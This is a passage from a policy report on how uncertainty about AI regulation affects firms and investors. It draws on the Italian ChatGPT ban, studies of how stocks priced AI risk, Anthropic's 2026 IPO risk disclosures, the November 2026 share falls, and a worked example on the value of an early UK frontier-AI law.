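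Italy provides a sharper test, because its privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT with almost no warning on 31 March 2023. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* compares Italian firms with similar ones elsewhere in Europe, and finds that Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban. Few of these firms are likely to have had much to do with building the model, so this is useful evidence that businesses which only use AI can suffer from a decision aimed at its developer. However, the study measures the effect of losing a tool, and the fear of losing one might do less harm.

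The evidence that investors care about policy clarity itself is less direct. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Yanhui Shen, 2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to measure news about different AI risks and checked how each company's shares responded. Only news in a category labelled misinformation was reliably linked to returns. Shares that rose most with this news earned an extra 0.49% to 0.57% a month, or roughly 6% to 7% a year.

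The largest peaks in that category came from policy events, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and American executive orders. Yanhui Shen therefore interprets more news as a sign of clearer policy, and the extra return as compensation for owning shares that do badly when policy is unclear. If this is right, uncertainty makes it more expensive for these companies to raise money. But the link between news and clarity needs better evidence, because a new law can generate many headlines and still leave companies confused.

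None of these studies isolates uncertainty. Doing so would require an event that made firms less sure about future rules without making them expect stricter or lighter ones. Biden's order, the AI Act proposal and the Italian ban all changed how strict firms expected the rules to be. Studies of these events also provide little evidence about British rules on frontier models. GovAI's study of delayed releases is closer to the British case, but it was not designed to measure uncertainty.

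### What firms say

In a 2024 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which Kris Shen cites, 47% of executives named regulatory uncertainty as a top barrier to adopting AI. In a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics, British firms most often named difficulty finding a use for AI as a barrier, followed by cost and a lack of skills. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and a firm that names regulation as a barrier may not have changed its plans because of it.

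Businesses may also be unsure about the technology itself. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes uncertainty about the risks of AI as a major barrier to its adoption by companies. Clearer law could settle who pays when a model fails, but a hospital would still need to find out how often the model is likely to fail.

The prospect of regulation encourages some kinds of spending. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier research, found that staff who work on responsible AI often use existing and expected laws to persuade managers to fund their work. The EU's AI Act helped them do this before its rules applied. An expected law might therefore lead a company to delay a new product and hire more people to check its existing ones.

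People may not know whether a law applies to them, even after it has passed. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, 2026) reports that of more than five million records on Hugging Face, including model descriptions and discussions, just over 1,500 mentioned the AI Act, or about 0.03%. Some developers claimed that the Act did not cover them because theirs was not a general-purpose model. The low figure is weak evidence of confusion, since many of the records probably belong to hobbyists with no reason to mention the Act, but the paper's call for clearer guidance on the Act's scope is reasonable.

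In the prospectus for its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic said that AI laws were changing quickly across different countries and creating uncertainty about how it could develop and sell its models, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported. The list of risks takes up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The length means little, because companies commonly list every risk they can think of. Leaving one out could help investors sue them later.

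The events Anthropic described are better evidence than the general warnings. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Department of Defense labelled the company a supply chain risk. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) adds that Anthropic thinks these decisions might cost it significant revenue. The company also warned that the government could repeat June's export restrictions.

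Anthropic fears that officials may single it out because of its views on AI safety. The Italian report *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026) lists possible consequences, including investigations, harsher enforcement than its rivals face, and worse treatment over public contracts and staff visas. This uncertainty would remain even if the written rules were clear, because it concerns how officials use their discretion.

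Insurance offers only limited protection. Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News reported.

### The firms with the most at stake

Government decisions matter most to the companies that build frontier AI and those that supply them with chips and data centres, but the two groups depend on different decisions.

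| Type of firm | Decision that could hurt it most | How easily it can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | An order to withdraw, delay or stop training a model | With difficulty, because of rivals and fixed payments |
| Chipmaker | A refusal to license exports | With difficulty, because it designs chips and orders parts long before it sells them |
| Data centre builder | A pause in construction, or a refusal of planning permission or power | Fairly easily before construction, hardly at all afterwards |
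| Start-up that uses another company's model | A restriction on the model it relies on | Only while its money lasts |
| Established business adopting AI | New liability or rules for its own sector | Usually for a year or more |

#### The share falls of November 2026

Data centres were an election issue in the United States well before the midterms. By August, candidates from both parties had spent more than $35 million on advertisements against data centres, according to *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq*. On 3 November, the Democrats won control of Congress, and voters in several places approved restrictions on building data centres.

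Two days later, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. Nvidia lost 9.3% and its competitor AMD 17.3%, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Wall Street Has AI-Induced Bloodbath As Exchange Has Worst Day Of Year*. Investors feared that new restrictions would slow data centre construction. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS that possible pauses put at risk about 30% of the capacity expected to open in the United States in 2028.

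The election was only part of the cause. The S&P 500 had risen 1.6% on the Wednesday, when investors already knew the result. The chip designers Qualcomm and Arm then disappointed investors with their results or forecasts. Rising interest rates had also made it harder for smaller data centre companies to borrow since late summer. But CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* reports that Nvidia had already fallen 3.2% on the Wednesday, while the wider market was rising. That supports the view that investors were worried about AI in particular after the vote.

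Shares in smaller data-centre builders fell further than those of the largest technology companies. Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN each fell more than 14% on the Thursday, while Amazon fell 2.5% and Alphabet, Google's parent, fell 2%. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose to a record high. A company like Amazon can absorb a delay to a data centre, but a firm that borrowed to build one may have no other business to support it.

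On 6 November, Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) reported doubts that Anthropic could go ahead with its listing that month. Anthropic went ahead, and on 18 November sold shares at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, raising $81.3 billion. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day, even as American share indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

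Investors backed Anthropic, a leading AI developer, despite policy uncertainty, though the uncertainty may have lowered the price they were willing to pay. The Tech Portal reported that the offer valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it might issue, compared with the $2 trillion discussed in October.

#### A lawsuit and two investigations

Courts and regulators can create uncertainty without any new law. In November, a group of advocacy organisations sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies had knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The organisations want to block further development of the most advanced models and are relying on California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal.

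A court order to stop development would threaten a frontier developer's whole business, and the developer could do little to prepare for it. But Anthropic priced its shares above the expected range six days after the groups filed their suit on 12 November. Investors evidently did not think such an order was likely enough to stay away.

The risk from the European Commission's planned proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI is easier to measure. Fines can reach 3% of annual turnover. Anthropic had revenue of about $35 billion in the year to September, so its maximum fine would be roughly $1 billion, less than 1% of its cash and short-term investments. An order to restrict a model across the EU would probably hurt more than a fine. Both companies also have to plan without knowing whether the AI Act covers their internal tests.

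### Large firms, start-ups and adopters

Large developers face most of the regulation, but they can handle uncertainty about it better than smaller firms can. They can employ lawyers in every important market, prepare for several possible laws at once, and lobby for the one they prefer. Anthropic's $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments would let it survive a delay that would ruin almost any start-up.

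A start-up often cannot afford to wait. If it has money for nine months and investors won't provide more until the rules are clear, it will close before the government decides. Size thresholds like those in California and New York remove much of the direct burden on start-ups, and help most when a start-up can be sure it falls below them. But a British start-up that builds its product on Claude also depends on decisions in Washington about Anthropic. It can reduce that risk by making its product work with several models, at some extra cost.

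Established adopters have the most freedom to wait, although the Italian ban shows that they can be affected too. According to SCL, the Commons business committee argues that clear safeguards would give small firms in particular more confidence to use AI. Small firms cannot test a frontier model themselves, so they have the most to gain from an independent check. But a frontier law will make less difference if their main problem is finding a use for AI, as the official survey suggests.

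### Would an early law reduce the uncertainty?

Supporters of legislation say delaying it is bad for business. Erin Young of the Institute of Directors, which represents company leaders, made the business case for rules, saying effective governance "isn't a brake pedal" but a way for boards to set a company's direction, according to Computer Weekly.

Without a law, governments can also improvise. After a US order took Fable 5 off the market in June, Austria reportedly urged the EU to attract Anthropic, and The Recursive's *You can't regulate your way to AI sovereignty* noted that Europe's legal predictability had become a selling point. The article questions whether this would be enough to create a European AI industry.

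Critics in GIS Reports' *The AI Act* argue that the EU's AI Act is too incomplete to give firms legal certainty. According to Jarroba's *AI Regulation*, the EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028.

Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) argued, before the delay was final, that announcing strict rules and then postponing them would damage the EU's credibility. The delay also rewards companies that ignored the August 2026 deadline, which gained at least 16 months, over those that spent money early to meet it. Both now have a reason to put off preparing for the next deadline in case it also moves.

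The earlier example shows how much a firm might gain from a prompt decision. If the government announced its choice today, the company would invest at once under light rules and drop the project under strict ones. Before it knew the answer, this would be worth:

½ × £60m + ½ × £0 = £30m

The early decision is worth only £3m to a company that could safely wait, because it already expected £27m, but £20m to a company with fast rivals, which expected £10m. Clarity is therefore worth most to firms that cannot safely wait, which may help explain why some developers ask for legislation.

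Now suppose a hurried government is more likely to write unsuitable rules, so the chance of strict ones rises from 50% to 60%. The early decision is then worth £24m. The company with fast rivals still prefers it, but the one that can wait prefers a later decision. These figures cover only the company's profits. If the project is dangerous, the public may be better off when strict rules stop it.

An early law helps in either case only if it specifies which rules firms will face. An Act that left the choice between light and strict rules to later regulations would barely change the company's calculation. The business committee's proposal has this weakness, because ministers would decide afterwards which systems count as high-risk. Smith made a similar complaint about the AI clause in the CSR Bill.

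Writing every detail into an Act can make a bad rule hard to change. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is clear, but dangerous models may fall below it as training becomes more efficient. A duty to report serious incidents, or to give inspectors access, is much less likely to go out of date. Parliament could put those duties in an Act now and leave thresholds to regulations, with a fixed date for publishing them, a minimum notice period before they apply and a regular review. Firms would still not know every rule at first, but they would know when the rest were due.
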